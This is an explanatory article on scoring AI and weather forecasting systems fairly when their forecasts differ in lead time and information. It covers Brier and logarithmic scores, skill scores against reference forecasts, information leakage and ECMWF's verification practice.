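# Scoring AI forecasting systems fairly when their predictions are made at different times and with different information

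## Why the date of a forecast changes what its score means

An AI forecasting system is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Researchers test these systems by collecting many probabilities, waiting for the outcomes and measuring how far the probabilities were from them. The score depends on both the system's skill and how much information was public when it answered, so two equally skilled systems can get quite different scores on the same questions if they answer at different times.

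*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice of testing language models on forecasting questions back to ForecastQA, a 2021 set of 10,392 multiple-choice questions on which the models of the time did clearly worse than people. Autocast followed in 2022 with questions from prediction markets, and later benchmarks, including the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, moved to events that had not yet happened. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still put superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison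 date from 2024.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and he hopes automated forecasts will inform AI policy and grantmaking. A grantmaker who asks in January about an event in June needs to know how accurate the system is five months ahead. Its average score on forecasts made a day or two before the outcome is a poor guide to that.

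### One question from opening to resolution

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question on whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The forecast date is the moment at which a forecaster answers or, in a test on past events, is treated as having answered. For this question, it is 1 July 2026. Resolution is the point at which the outcome is settled and scoring can begin, which was 13 August, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its estimate. The lead time, from the forecast date to the event or scheduled close, is 43 days.

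A forecaster's information set is everything they could have known or looked up on the forecast date. On 1 July it included the 0.6% itself, from the *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) of 14 May, and the monthly figures of 12 June. According to Caithness Business' *UK GDP* (2026), the monthly figures showed a fall of 0.1% in April but growth of 0.7% over three months. Information enters the set only when it becomes public, so the second-quarter growth figure was outside it even though the quarter had ended the day before.

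More information arrived on 16 July. Türkiye's Ministry of Trade's *UK Economy Grew by 0.1% MoM in May 2026* (2026) relays the ONS figures, which showed growth of 0.1% in May and, again, 0.7% over three months. The three months to May include March, a strong month that belongs to the first quarter, so a forecaster who used the 0.7% to predict second-quarter growth would have moved towards "yes", the wrong way. City economists avoided this mistake. Their forecasts were in line with the eventual figure, as MPA's *Mortgage market feels the strain as GDP growth masks softer underlying conditions* (2026) reports, even though they expected output to shrink in June and it grew.

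On 13 August, ONS (2026) put the quarter's growth at 0.4%, and the answer was "no". On 30 September, ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) raised the figure to 0.5%. That revision would have reversed the answer to a question with a threshold of 0.4%, so a well-written question names the release that settles it.

Two further dates matter when the forecaster is an AI system. The knowledge cutoff is the stated end date of the model's training data. A model with a cutoff of October 2025, answering on 1 July 2026 without tools, would have no information about April's fall in output. Web search can fill that gap. If researchers run the test retrospectively, they also need a retrieval cutoff, and the system's search results may contain nothing from after that date. For this question the retrieval cutoff is 1 July.

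### Turning a probability into a score

The commonest measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm, so that here too lower is better. (Some writers leave out the minus sign, which turns the scale round.)

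Suppose a forecaster answers the GDP question on three dates, with probabilities invented for illustration. The outcome was "no", so y = 0.

| Forecast date | Lead time | Probability of "yes" | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 43 days | 0.40 | 0.40² = 0.16 | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| 17 July | 27 days | 0.20 | 0.20² = 0.04 | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| 12 August | 1 day | 0.05 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | −ln 0.95 = 0.05 |

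The Brier score on the last date is one sixty-fourth of the score on the first, though the forecaster did nothing more skillful than read the news.

The two measures differ most in how they treat forecasts that are certain and wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score has no limit. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an introduction to scoring that uses an imaginary football match, includes a forecaster who is certain of a draw and gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score when Brazil wins. One such forecast makes any average that includes it infinitely bad, so testers who use this score often have to keep probabilities away from exactly 0 and 1.

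Counting correct answers doesn't distinguish an accurate probability from an overconfident one. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, to which Alice assigns 60% and Bob assigns 100%. Both are betting on "yes", so they will be right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better). The Brier score separates them because it is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe.

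The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes that "yes" has probability p and reports f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than one's true belief raises the expected penalty. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f), also has its minimum at f = p. Plain distance from the outcome lacks this property because its expected value, p + f(1 − 2p), is a straight line in f, so the best report is f = 0 or f = 1. Someone who believes the probability is 40% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 40% but only 0.40 for reporting 0%.

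Weighting scores by time can also make a proper scoring rule reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a platform that weighted each Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime in which the forecaster took part. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The score of someone who forecasts only for the first two weeks gets full weight if the answer is "yes" and a weight of 14/365 if it is "no". A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore minimizes their expected weighted penalty by reporting about 74%.

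The forecast date matters so much because of the term p(1 − p) in the equation above, which a forecaster cannot reduce by reporting a different probability. If a forecaster's 40% on 1 July is exactly right given the evidence, the expected Brier score is 0.24. For a forecaster whose 5% on 12 August is exactly right, it is 0.0475, though neither has made any error of judgement. New evidence, used well, lowers the expected score by the variance of the revision it produces. For example, if a release will move a sound probability of 0.40 to either 0.20 or 0.60 with equal chance, the variance of the revision is 0.04. The expected score falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.20, the average of 0.16 and 0.24. A single release can still mislead, as the July figures might have.

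Leaderboards often convert the Brier score into something easier to read. The Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced for ForecastBench, is

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Higher scores on the index are better and 100 is perfect, but a score is not the percentage of answers that were correct. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which has a square root of 0.5 and becomes 50 on the index. When the index was introduced, superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6 and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9, both after ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty.

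The index depends on whether Brier scores are averaged before or after conversion. On a single question, it measures only the forecast's distance from the outcome, which is the improper rule described above. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew an early claim that the index was strictly proper. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and then converts the average, which leaves the ranking by average Brier score unchanged. For the three forecasts in the table, this gives 74.0. Converting each forecast first gives 60, 80 and 95, which average 78.3.

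### How much scores improve as the event nears

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, show this effect on a large scale because their prices serve as constantly updated probabilities. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, scored daily prices on one of them, Polymarket. The Brier score was 0.032 with up to 30 days left, 0.063 at 30–60 days, about 0.085 at 60–180 days and 0.107 beyond that. These scores are better than they would be for all markets, since the sample contains only markets in which one side had stayed at 90% or higher for a week, without a large reversal afterwards. The increase with time remaining is more informative, but it also reflects differences between markets, because only long-running ones can have six months left.

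*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) follows the same daily temperature events over their last 48 hours. Brier and logarithmic scores improved slowly between 48 and 30 hours before the day's peak temperature and much faster in the final 12 hours. How much a forecast's score gains from a day's delay therefore depends on how close the event is.

Language models' Brier scores also tended to improve as resolution approached in Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built by Yang and colleagues. They warn that comparing raw scores across lead times confuses skill with the difficulty of the event. They also exclude all forecasts from the last three hours, because quick access to news then matters more than reasoning. A common remedy is to compare each forecast with a simple reference forecast made at the same time, as weather services do with skill scores.

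### Unequal information and leaked information

Two AI systems can differ in what they know because of their forecast dates, search access or training data. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) varied forecast date and search access separately. Ten models forecast the same 150 markets at five points between opening and close, once with web search and once without.

Search can greatly improve a system's score. On 64 live markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had a Brier score of 0.3609 without search, which is worse than a constant 50% forecast and 3.6 times its score with search. Search improved its Brier Index by roughly 28 points. Wang and colleagues tested eight newer models on their own questions and found an average gain of 3.4 points. The two experiments used different systems, questions and lead times, and their results are too far apart to justify adding a fixed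 bonus to the scores of systems without search.

Differences in training data are harder to see, because a leaderboard may list models side by side without their cutoffs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) lists cutoffs of April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, June for Kimi-K2, and October for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If these models forecast a November 2025 event without search, the two with October cutoffs may have half a year more relevant news to draw on than Claude Opus 4.5, which is a legitimate advantage. If the event took place in August 2025, their training data may include the outcome, in which case their answers are not forecasts.

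This second case is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen through training data, search results and the choice of questions. They also caution that a stated knowledge cutoff does not rule out leakage.

Whether a document counts as a leak depends on the forecast date. A system that answers the GDP question as of 17 July may read the growth figures of 16 July, and its score is a valid measure of forecasting 27 days ahead. Ranking it above a system that answered on 1 July would be unfair, but both scores are still usable, because the tester can compare each with others from the same date. If a system meant to answer as of 1 July finds those figures through a faulty search filter, its score is invalid. The score does not measure a 43-day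 forecast, and it does not properly measure a 27-day one either, since nobody knows what else the filter let through. The tester has to fix the filter and run the question again, even if the leak made the forecast worse, as it could have here if the system had taken the 0.7% at face value.

A live test prevents leaked answers by using questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows. But a system that enters a week later, with search and a newer model, still has a legitimate information advantage over its competitors.

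## How weather forecasters score skill at each lead time

Weather services issue the same kinds of forecast every day, for lead times from a few hours to several weeks, so they have standard ways to separate a forecaster's skill from the ease of a short lead time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global weather models, has charts of its skill going back to 1981. It compares forecasts with the same lead time and measures each group against a simple reference forecast.

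### From a start time to a skill curve

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a public benchmark that compares AI weather models with ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Forecasts start at fixed times, midnight and noon Universal Time on every day of 2020, for a total of 732 start times. Each forecast describes the weather at a series of later moments, called its valid times. A forecast that starts at midnight on 1 January and describes midnight on 6 January has a lead time of five days.

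The tester then groups the forecasts by lead time, so all the five-day forecasts go together, whatever their start dates. Within each group, the tester compares the forecasts with the weather that followed and averages the errors. For forecasts of a single value, such as a temperature, the usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For probability forecasts, it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from one yes-or-no event to a range of values. To score a temperature forecast, the tester takes the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below each possible value, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, squares the differences, and adds them up. Lower scores are better on both measures.

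Finally, the tester divides each group's score by the score of a reference forecast for the same dates and the same lead time:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecast's score).

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse than the reference. The tester plots each system's scores against lead time to form a skill curve, then compares two systems by their scores at the same lead time.

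The ranking of forecasting systems can change with lead time. When Rasp and colleagues compared AI models that produce a single forecast with the average of ECMWF's ensemble (50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions), the AI models had lower errors for the first three to six days and higher errors after that. An average over all lead times would hide this change, and the winner would depend on how many long-range forecasts the tester had included. Grouping by lead time still does not give the systems equal information. The AI models' starting conditions used observations from up to nine hours after the official start time, compared with three hours for the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model.

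### Climatology, persistence and the anomaly correlation

The two classic reference forecasts are climatology and persistence. Climatology is the usual weather for the place and time of year. Rasp and colleagues compute it from the weather of 1990 to 2019, averaging over a 61-day window around each date and giving nearer days more weight. For a probability forecast, they treat the 30 years as 30 equally likely outcomes. Persistence is the forecast that today's weather will continue unchanged.

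Climatology makes no use of current conditions, so its average error is practically the same at every lead time. Dividing a forecast's error by climatology's puts scores on a common scale but doesn't offset the advantage of a short lead time. It is more useful for comparing places. Raw temperature errors five days ahead are largest over continents at high latitudes, and *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) maps those errors both raw and divided by how much the weather varies. Persistence is a good forecast for the next hour but usually a poor one for next week, so dividing by its error offsets part of the advantage of a short lead time.

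Forecasters also use climatology to calculate the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is a departure from climatology, such as 3°C warmer than usual. If f′ is the forecast anomaly at a point on the map and o′ is the observed one, the anomaly correlation is

ACC = Σ f′o′ ÷ √(Σ f′² × Σ o′²),

where the sums run over all points, weighted by area. The tester averages the result over dates. It is 1 when the forecast pattern matches the observed pattern exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. Doubling every forecast anomaly leaves it unchanged, so it measures whether the warm and cold areas are in the right places but not whether they are warm or cold enough. That is one reason to report RMSE as well.

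A little algebra connects the anomaly correlation to the skill score. Suppose the forecast anomalies are on average zero and as large as the observed ones, with variance A². The mean squared error of the forecast is then

A² + A² − 2A² × ACC = 2A²(1 − ACC).

Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its mean squared error is A². The skill against climatology is therefore 2 × ACC − 1. It is zero at a correlation of 50%, which is also where ECMWF says a forecast's error equals that of a climatological average. Skill is 0.20 at a correlation of 60% and 0.60 at 80%. If the tester uses RMSE instead of squared error, the skill at 80% is only 0.37, so a skill score means little unless the tester names the underlying measure.

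The same equation shows when persistence is a harder reference to beat than climatology. For a persistence forecast, ACC is the correlation between today's anomalies and those on the valid date. Persistence has a lower squared error than climatology until this correlation drops below 50%.

Skill can also rise because the reference forecast got worse. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows ECMWF's winter temperature forecasts for weeks three and four well ahead of persistence, which is new at that range. Persistence did badly in the last couple of winters, apparently because they lacked the long spells of stationary weather that favor it, so the larger gap is weak evidence that ECMWF's forecasts improved.

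To check for this, ECMWF also keeps reference forecasts from the older model version behind ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. That version, which was in operation in 2016, forecasts the same weather as the current model but is not upgraded, so a change in its score reflects how predictable the weather was. For example, the IFS's average error in a tropical cyclone's position three days ahead recently fell to a record low of just under 150 km. But the error has been roughly constant relative to the old model's for several years, and Haiden and colleagues attribute the record partly to a more predictable season.

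### Reporting skill as a number of days

A weather service can reduce a skill curve to one number by reporting the lead time at which skill falls to a chosen threshold. ECMWF has two primary measures of this kind. The first is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface falls to 80%. This surface lies about 5.5 km up, and its height reflects the large-scale flow. The second is the lead time at which skill in forecasting temperature about 1.5 km up, measured with the CRPS relative to climatology, falls to 25%. The US agency NOAA plots the number of days until the anomaly correlation falls to 80% and to 60%. By ECMWF's standard, as Rasp and colleagues quote it, a forecast below 60% is no longer useful for locating weather systems.

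For precipitation, ECMWF sets its thresholds to fall within the range of interest. Haiden and colleagues report that a score based on whether the forecast had the right category (dry, light or heavy) falls to its threshold of 45% at three to four days. For probability forecasts, the threshold is 10% skill against climatology, and skill falls to that level at about seven days. At that lead time, the forecasts' error is about a tenth smaller than the error from quoting the usual chance of rain.

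Forecasters can also express the difference between two systems in days. If one system's forecasts are as good seven days ahead as another's are six and a half days ahead, it leads by half a day. Haiden and colleagues estimate that AI models lead the IFS by about a third of a day for the large-scale flow outside the tropics and by about half a day for cyclone positions. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, equate a 10% improvement from AI in ECMWF's precipitation forecasts with a gain of half a day to a full day in lead time. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its AI models outperform their physics-based counterparts at almost all lead times for most variables.

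The number of days gained from an improvement in skill depends on how quickly skill falls with lead time. An improvement of 0.03 is equivalent to half a day of lead time where skill falls by 0.06 a day, but three days where it falls by 0.01 a day. Reports of a gain in days should therefore include the curve of skill against lead time, or at least the skill at several lead times.

Developers of AI weather models don't all follow the weather services' practice. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) reviewed the scores reported for eight leading models. The developers all reported RMSE for the two upper-air variables above, but otherwise chose different sets of measures.

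### Why skill scores from different lead times don't rank forecasters

Suppose two AI systems forecast world events, A 30 days ahead and B two days ahead. The numbers are invented.

| System | Lead time | Brier score | Reference forecast's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.18/0.20 = +0.10 |
| B | 2 days | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1 − 0.09/0.08 = −0.125 |

B's raw score is twice as good as A's, but its skill is worse. A's error was a tenth smaller than the reference's, while B's was an eighth larger. Someone who needs a forecast 30 days ahead would therefore do better with A than with the reference, but for a forecast two days ahead, the reference is a better choice than B.

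It does not follow that A is the better forecaster. The table has no score for A at two days or for B at 30 days, and the missing scores could look like this:

| Lead time | Reference | A's score | B's score | A's skill | B's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 2 days | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The original four scores are unchanged, but B beats A at both lead times. A looked better only because the reference was much easier to beat at 30 days than at two.

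A different reference could bias the comparison the other way. If both systems answered the same questions and the tester used a fixed base rate (the events' historical frequency, the equivalent of climatology), the reference score would be the same at both lead times. With a reference score of 0.20, A's skill would still be +0.10, but B's would be +0.55. A fixed reference favors the system that forecasts late, while one that quickly incorporates new information penalizes it. The tester can't know in advance that the two effects will cancel out.

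To rank A and B, the tester needs scores from both at the same lead time, preferably on the same questions. When Haiden and colleagues at ECMWF compared cyclone forecasts from the centre's own IFS and its AI counterpart, they used the same number of cases for both models and printed that number under the chart for each lead time.

### Pooling groups and dividing by small numbers

A leaderboard usually needs one figure per system, and there are two ways to combine the groups. The tester can average their skill scores, or can add up all the errors first and divide once. If group g contains n forecasts, with an average score of S for the forecaster and R for the reference, the second method gives

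pooled skill = 1 − (Σ nS ÷ Σ nR).

For B in the second table, with equal numbers of forecasts at each lead time, the average of the two skill scores is 0.0375. The pooled skill is 1 − 0.25/0.28, or 0.107. The results differ because pooled skill is a weighted average of the groups' skill scores, with weights nR:

pooled skill = Σ (nR × skill) ÷ Σ nR.

The 30-day group supplies 0.20 of the reference's combined 0.28, so it gets 71% of the weight. Pooling gives most weight to the lead times where the reference did badly, which tend to be the long ones.

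A system's mix of lead times can therefore change its pooled skill even if its skill at each lead time stays the same. If B makes 80 forecasts at 30 days and 20 at two days, its pooled skill is 0.17. If it makes 20 at 30 days and 80 at two days, its pooled skill is zero. A tester who wants to pool results should give every system the same mix of lead times or fix the weight of each lead time beforehand.

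Averaging avoids that problem only if the tester fixes the weights, and it is more easily distorted when the reference's error is close to zero. Suppose a reference gives 2% to each of 50 questions two days before they close, and a forecaster gives 4%. If all 50 resolve "no", the Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0016, and the forecaster's skill is −3. If one resolves "yes", the scores are 0.0196 and 0.0200, and the skill is −0.02, though the forecasts are identical. In an average of groups, a single −3 would outweigh several good results, because skill can't rise above 1 but has no lower limit. The difference in Brier scores is tiny in both cases (0.0012 and 0.0004), so it is worth reporting next to the skill score.

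Calculating a skill score for each question and averaging the scores is worse still, because it also removes the incentive to report true beliefs that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose the reference forecast is 5%. The tester divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.05² if the answer is "no" and by 0.95² if it is "yes", so an error on "no" counts 361 times as much. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.3%. Pooling over many questions largely removes the incentive to misreport, because one outcome barely changes the reference's total error, which is the denominator.

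### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF had to deal with these problems in the AI Weather Quest, a competition it has run since August 2025 for AI forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Teams submit new live forecasts every week. They forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world by giving a probability to each of five ranges. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the organizers define the ranges from 100 past observations, using five dates around the target date in each of 20 years. The ranges are equally likely by construction, so climatology gives 20% to each.

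The score is the ranked probability score, which works like the CRPS but adds up squared gaps at the boundaries between ranges. It penalizes high probability on a range next to the right one less than high probability on a distant one. Climatology's score depends on the outcome, and is 0.40 if the middle range occurs (the sum of squared gaps of 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04) and 1.20 if the lowest or highest range occurs. The denominator of the skill score is therefore up to three times as large in unusual weather as in ordinary weather, so a simple average of weekly skill scores would give the same absolute improvement more weight in an ordinary week.

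ECMWF pools errors over all weeks and places in a 13-week period before dividing them by climatology's errors. It keeps separate leaderboards for the two lead times (days 19–25 and days 26–32). To be ranked for the period, a team has to submit forecasts every week from the same model, so no team can skip the difficult weeks. However, ECMWF combines the three weather variables by taking a plain average of their skill scores, which gives each variable the same weight regardless of the size of climatology's errors.

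Most teams have found climatology hard to beat. Of the 18 eligible teams for December 2025 to February 2026, seven had positive skill three weeks ahead and seven had it four weeks ahead, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026). MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct the IFS's forecasts, led at both lead times in that period and the one before, according to Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Weather Quest*. It significantly outperformed the IFS on all three variables. The best system that did not use the IFS's forecasts had few significant advantages over the IFS except for precipitation.

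AI models lead the IFS at almost all lead times in ECMWF's medium-range evaluations. At three to four weeks, only some AI models clearly lead it, and the strongest of those depends on the IFS. A claim that AI forecasts the weather better than physics-based models therefore needs to specify a lead time. ECMWF counted more than 45 teams in the Quest's first year and has decided to continue it as a long-term benchmark.

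### What carries over to questions about world events

Testers of AI forecasting systems can adopt most of weather forecasters' procedure, although the questions they ask create difficulties. They can choose the lead times in advance, put the same questions to every system, take the reference forecast on the same date as the others, and pool errors across questions before dividing by the reference forecast's pooled error.

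Weather provides far more cases than event questions do. The 732 start times in WeatherBench 2 each yield a forecast at every lead time for thousands of places. Neighboring places and consecutive days have similar weather, so fewer of these cases are independent, but Rasp and colleagues consider one year enough for most measures. Extremes such as hurricanes and heat waves need longer samples. Event questions have a similar shortage of cases. TimeSeek, the experiment that followed markets from opening to close, had 150 questions. If we assume that the difference between two systems' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the average difference over 150 independent questions has a standard error of 0.012. A true gap of 0.02 could easily go undetected, and splitting the questions among several lead times would make it even harder to detect.

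Most events also have no climatology. For the question on UK growth, a tester could count how often past quarters exceeded 0.6%. For a question on whether a particular government will fall by March, the tester has to decide which past governments are comparable, and that choice can determine whether a system appears to have any skill. Suppose 10% of such questions resolve "yes" and a system has a Brier score of 0.095. Its skill is +0.05 against a constant reference forecast of 20%, which scores 0.100, but −0.03 against a constant forecast of 5%, which scores 0.0925. Testers therefore need to set the base rate before they see the outcomes. If a prediction market covers the question, they can instead use its price at the time of the forecast as the reference.

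A persistence forecast predicts that nothing will change, which on a yes-or-no question often means a probability of 0% or 100%. On 1 July, for example, the latest quarterly growth figure was 0.6%, and the question was whether growth would exceed 0.6%. A persistence forecast would repeat the 0.6% and so give "no" a probability of 100%. This was correct, so the reference forecast's Brier score was zero, and the skill score for the question is undefined because its formula divides by that score. Giving "no change" the probability it has had in similar cases avoids the division by zero and makes a fairer reference.

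Event questions also run for different lengths of time. Every WeatherBench start date contributes to both the two-day and the ten-day group, so the two groups cover nearly the same weather. But only event questions that stay open for at least 60 days can contribute to a 60-day group, and these may differ in kind from questions that last a week. A skill curve drawn from all available questions therefore mixes the effects of lead time and question type. Using only questions that were open at every lead time on the curve solves this, but it leaves out the short ones.

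Early resolution causes a related problem. A weather forecast's valid time is fixed, but a question about whether something will happen by 31 December ends as soon as it happens. Questions that end early have usually resolved "yes", so the share of "no" answers grows among those still open as the deadline approaches. Measuring lead time back from each question's actual end makes the problem worse, because it groups forecasts by a date that nobody knew when making them. Measuring back from the scheduled close avoids that, although the later groups still contain only the questions that remained open.

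ECMWF's practice of scoring an old model alongside the new one may be the easiest to copy. A benchmark could run one unchanged AI system on every new batch of questions. If that system's scores improved along with all the others, the new batch was probably easier. The old system would need access to current news, just as ECMWF's old model starts each forecast from fresh observations. Otherwise its scores would worsen as its training data aged, making newer systems' progress look faster than it was.

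## What it takes to give two forecasters the same information

Two AI systems can answer the same question on the same day and still have different information, because only one can search the web or because they search in different places. The effect of this difference on their scores is easy to calculate when one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more. Otherwise, the tester has to change the experiment, and both weather forecasters and economists have found ways to do that.

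### What extra information is worth

Call a forecast ideal if it is the correct probability given the forecaster's information set. Let f be the ideal forecast from a smaller information set, g the ideal forecast from a larger set that contains it, and y the outcome (1 or 0). The error of f has two parts:

y − f = (y − g) + (g − f).

Squaring both sides and taking expected values, written E, gives

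E(y − f)² = E(y − g)² + E(g − f)² + 2E[(y − g)(g − f)].

The last term is zero. Someone with the larger information set can work out both forecasts, so to them g − f is a known number, while y − g averages zero because g is the correct probability. This leaves

expected Brier score of f = expected Brier score of g + E(g − f)².

The better-informed forecast wins by the expected squared difference between the two forecasts.

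For example, suppose a question is equally likely to resolve "yes" or "no". Without further information, the ideal forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25. A signal then moves the probability to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. The ideal forecast with the signal has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The difference in scores is 0.09, which is the square of 0.3, the distance between the two forecasts in either case.

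Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that the larger information set gives an expected score at least as good as the smaller one under any strictly proper scoring rule. In the example, the logarithmic score improves from 0.69 to 0.50. Holzmann and Eulert also show that the two expected scores are equal when the extra information doesn't change the probability of the outcome. Ten more news articles that repeat a press release the system has already read give it no advantage, so a tester doesn't need to give two systems identical text.

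The theorem covers only ideal forecasts, and real forecasters misjudge evidence. If someone with the larger set of information reports r instead of the ideal forecast g, their expected score is worse by E(g − r)². The score therefore depends on both the information and how well the forecaster used it. Suppose a weak signal moves the probability to 0.6 or 0.4. A forecaster who reports those probabilities has an expected score of 0.24. An overconfident forecaster who reports 0.95 or 0.05 instead has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.35² = 0.3625, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who never saw the signal and said 50%.

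If the system with less information has the better expected score, it must have used its information better, because the other system had an advantage. A tester can't draw the same conclusion when the system with more information does better, since the extra information alone may be the reason.

### Comparing a forecaster with itself at two dates

A forecaster who forgets nothing gains information every day, so the expected squared error of ideal forecasts of an event cannot rise as the event gets closer. Patton and Timmermann use this to test whether forecasters make good use of new information in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (2011).

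Forecasts made at different lead times have to be compared on the same events. Patton and Timmermann give the example of the US economy, which became much less volatile around 1984. In 1982, even a forecaster who made no mistakes could well have had a larger expected error for 1983 than for 1985.

If a forecaster's error on the same events rises as the events get closer, the forecaster is doing something wrong. Patton and Timmermann construct a case in which a variable depends mainly on its value two periods earlier. Predicting it from the latest value gives a mean squared error of 75% of the variable's variance, while predicting it two periods ahead, from the value before that, gives 28%. The forecaster would do better to repeat the older forecast. An AI system that scores worse two days before questions close than 30 days before, on the same large set of questions, has a similar problem,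 perhaps because it overreacts to news.

A tester can run a related check before any question has resolved. For ideal forecasts, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the expected Brier score. In the example with the strong signal, this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. As the expected Brier score falls, the forecasts must spread further from their average, so the tester can look for that spread during a live test. Passing the check is only weak evidence of skill because, as Patton and Timmermann point out, forecasts of an invented series unrelated to the real one could also pass.

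Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to the US Federal Reserve's staff forecasts and found violations for economic growth and both inflation measures they examined. For one of the inflation measures, the forecasts varied more at long lead times than at short ones. The forecasts were made on irregular dates, so a lead time labelled "one quarter" could be one, two or three months. Patton and Timmermann show that the expected pattern still holds with such coarse groups as long as each short-range forecast has an earlier counterpart for the same event and the choice of dates is unrelated to the errors. Testers of AI systems could group lead times the same way when they have few questions.

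### When each forecaster knows something the other doesn't

One AI system may have a later training cutoff while another has better search. Each then has information the other lacks, and the tester doesn't know which system has the advantage.

Scores can't settle the matter, and neither can a closer look at the forecasts. Suppose source A moves the probability of an even-odds question to 0.8 or 0.2, and source B moves it to 0.7 or 0.3. A forecaster with source B who reads it perfectly will report 0.7 or 0.3 and expect a Brier score of 0.21. Now take a forecaster with source A who mistakes good news for bad, or bad for good, one time in six, and who allows for this. When the news looks good, the correct probability is

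(5/6 × 0.8) + (1/6 × 0.2) = 0.7.

This forecaster will also report 0.7 or 0.3, and be right equally often. One forecaster reads a poor source well and the other reads a good source badly, but the tester can't tell them apart using any statistic calculated from their forecasts and the outcomes. To find out which is which, the tester has to give both the same source and run the test again.

### Nine hours of look-ahead in AI weather forecasts

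A weather model starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Weather services make this estimate by combining a short forecast with observations from a window of several hours around that moment. ECMWF's operational high-resolution forecast, HRES, uses six-hour windows. Its estimate for noon Universal Time (12 UTC) includes observations from 09 to 15 UTC, up to three hours after the official start. ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, uses 12-hour windows. Its estimate for noon includes observations from 09 to 21 UTC, up to nine hours after the official start.

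AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, and their developers have tended to start the test forecasts from it too. ERA5 estimates the weather at 12 and 18 UTC from the same window of observations, which ends nine hours after 12 UTC and three hours after 18 UTC. The same pattern holds for 00 and 06 UTC. HRES always uses observations made up to three hours after the start. An AI forecast started from ERA5 therefore has six more hours of observations than HRES at 00 and 12 UTC, and no extra hours at 06 and 18 UTC.

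Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) used this pattern in *GraphCast* to compare HRES fairly with their own AI model, built at Google DeepMind. They started GraphCast only at 06 and 18 UTC. They scored it only at 12-hour steps, so that the ERA5 estimates used as correct answers also had three hours of look-ahead. An ERA5 estimate for 12 UTC would have included nine hours of later observations, which could have made GraphCast's task harder than that of HRES.

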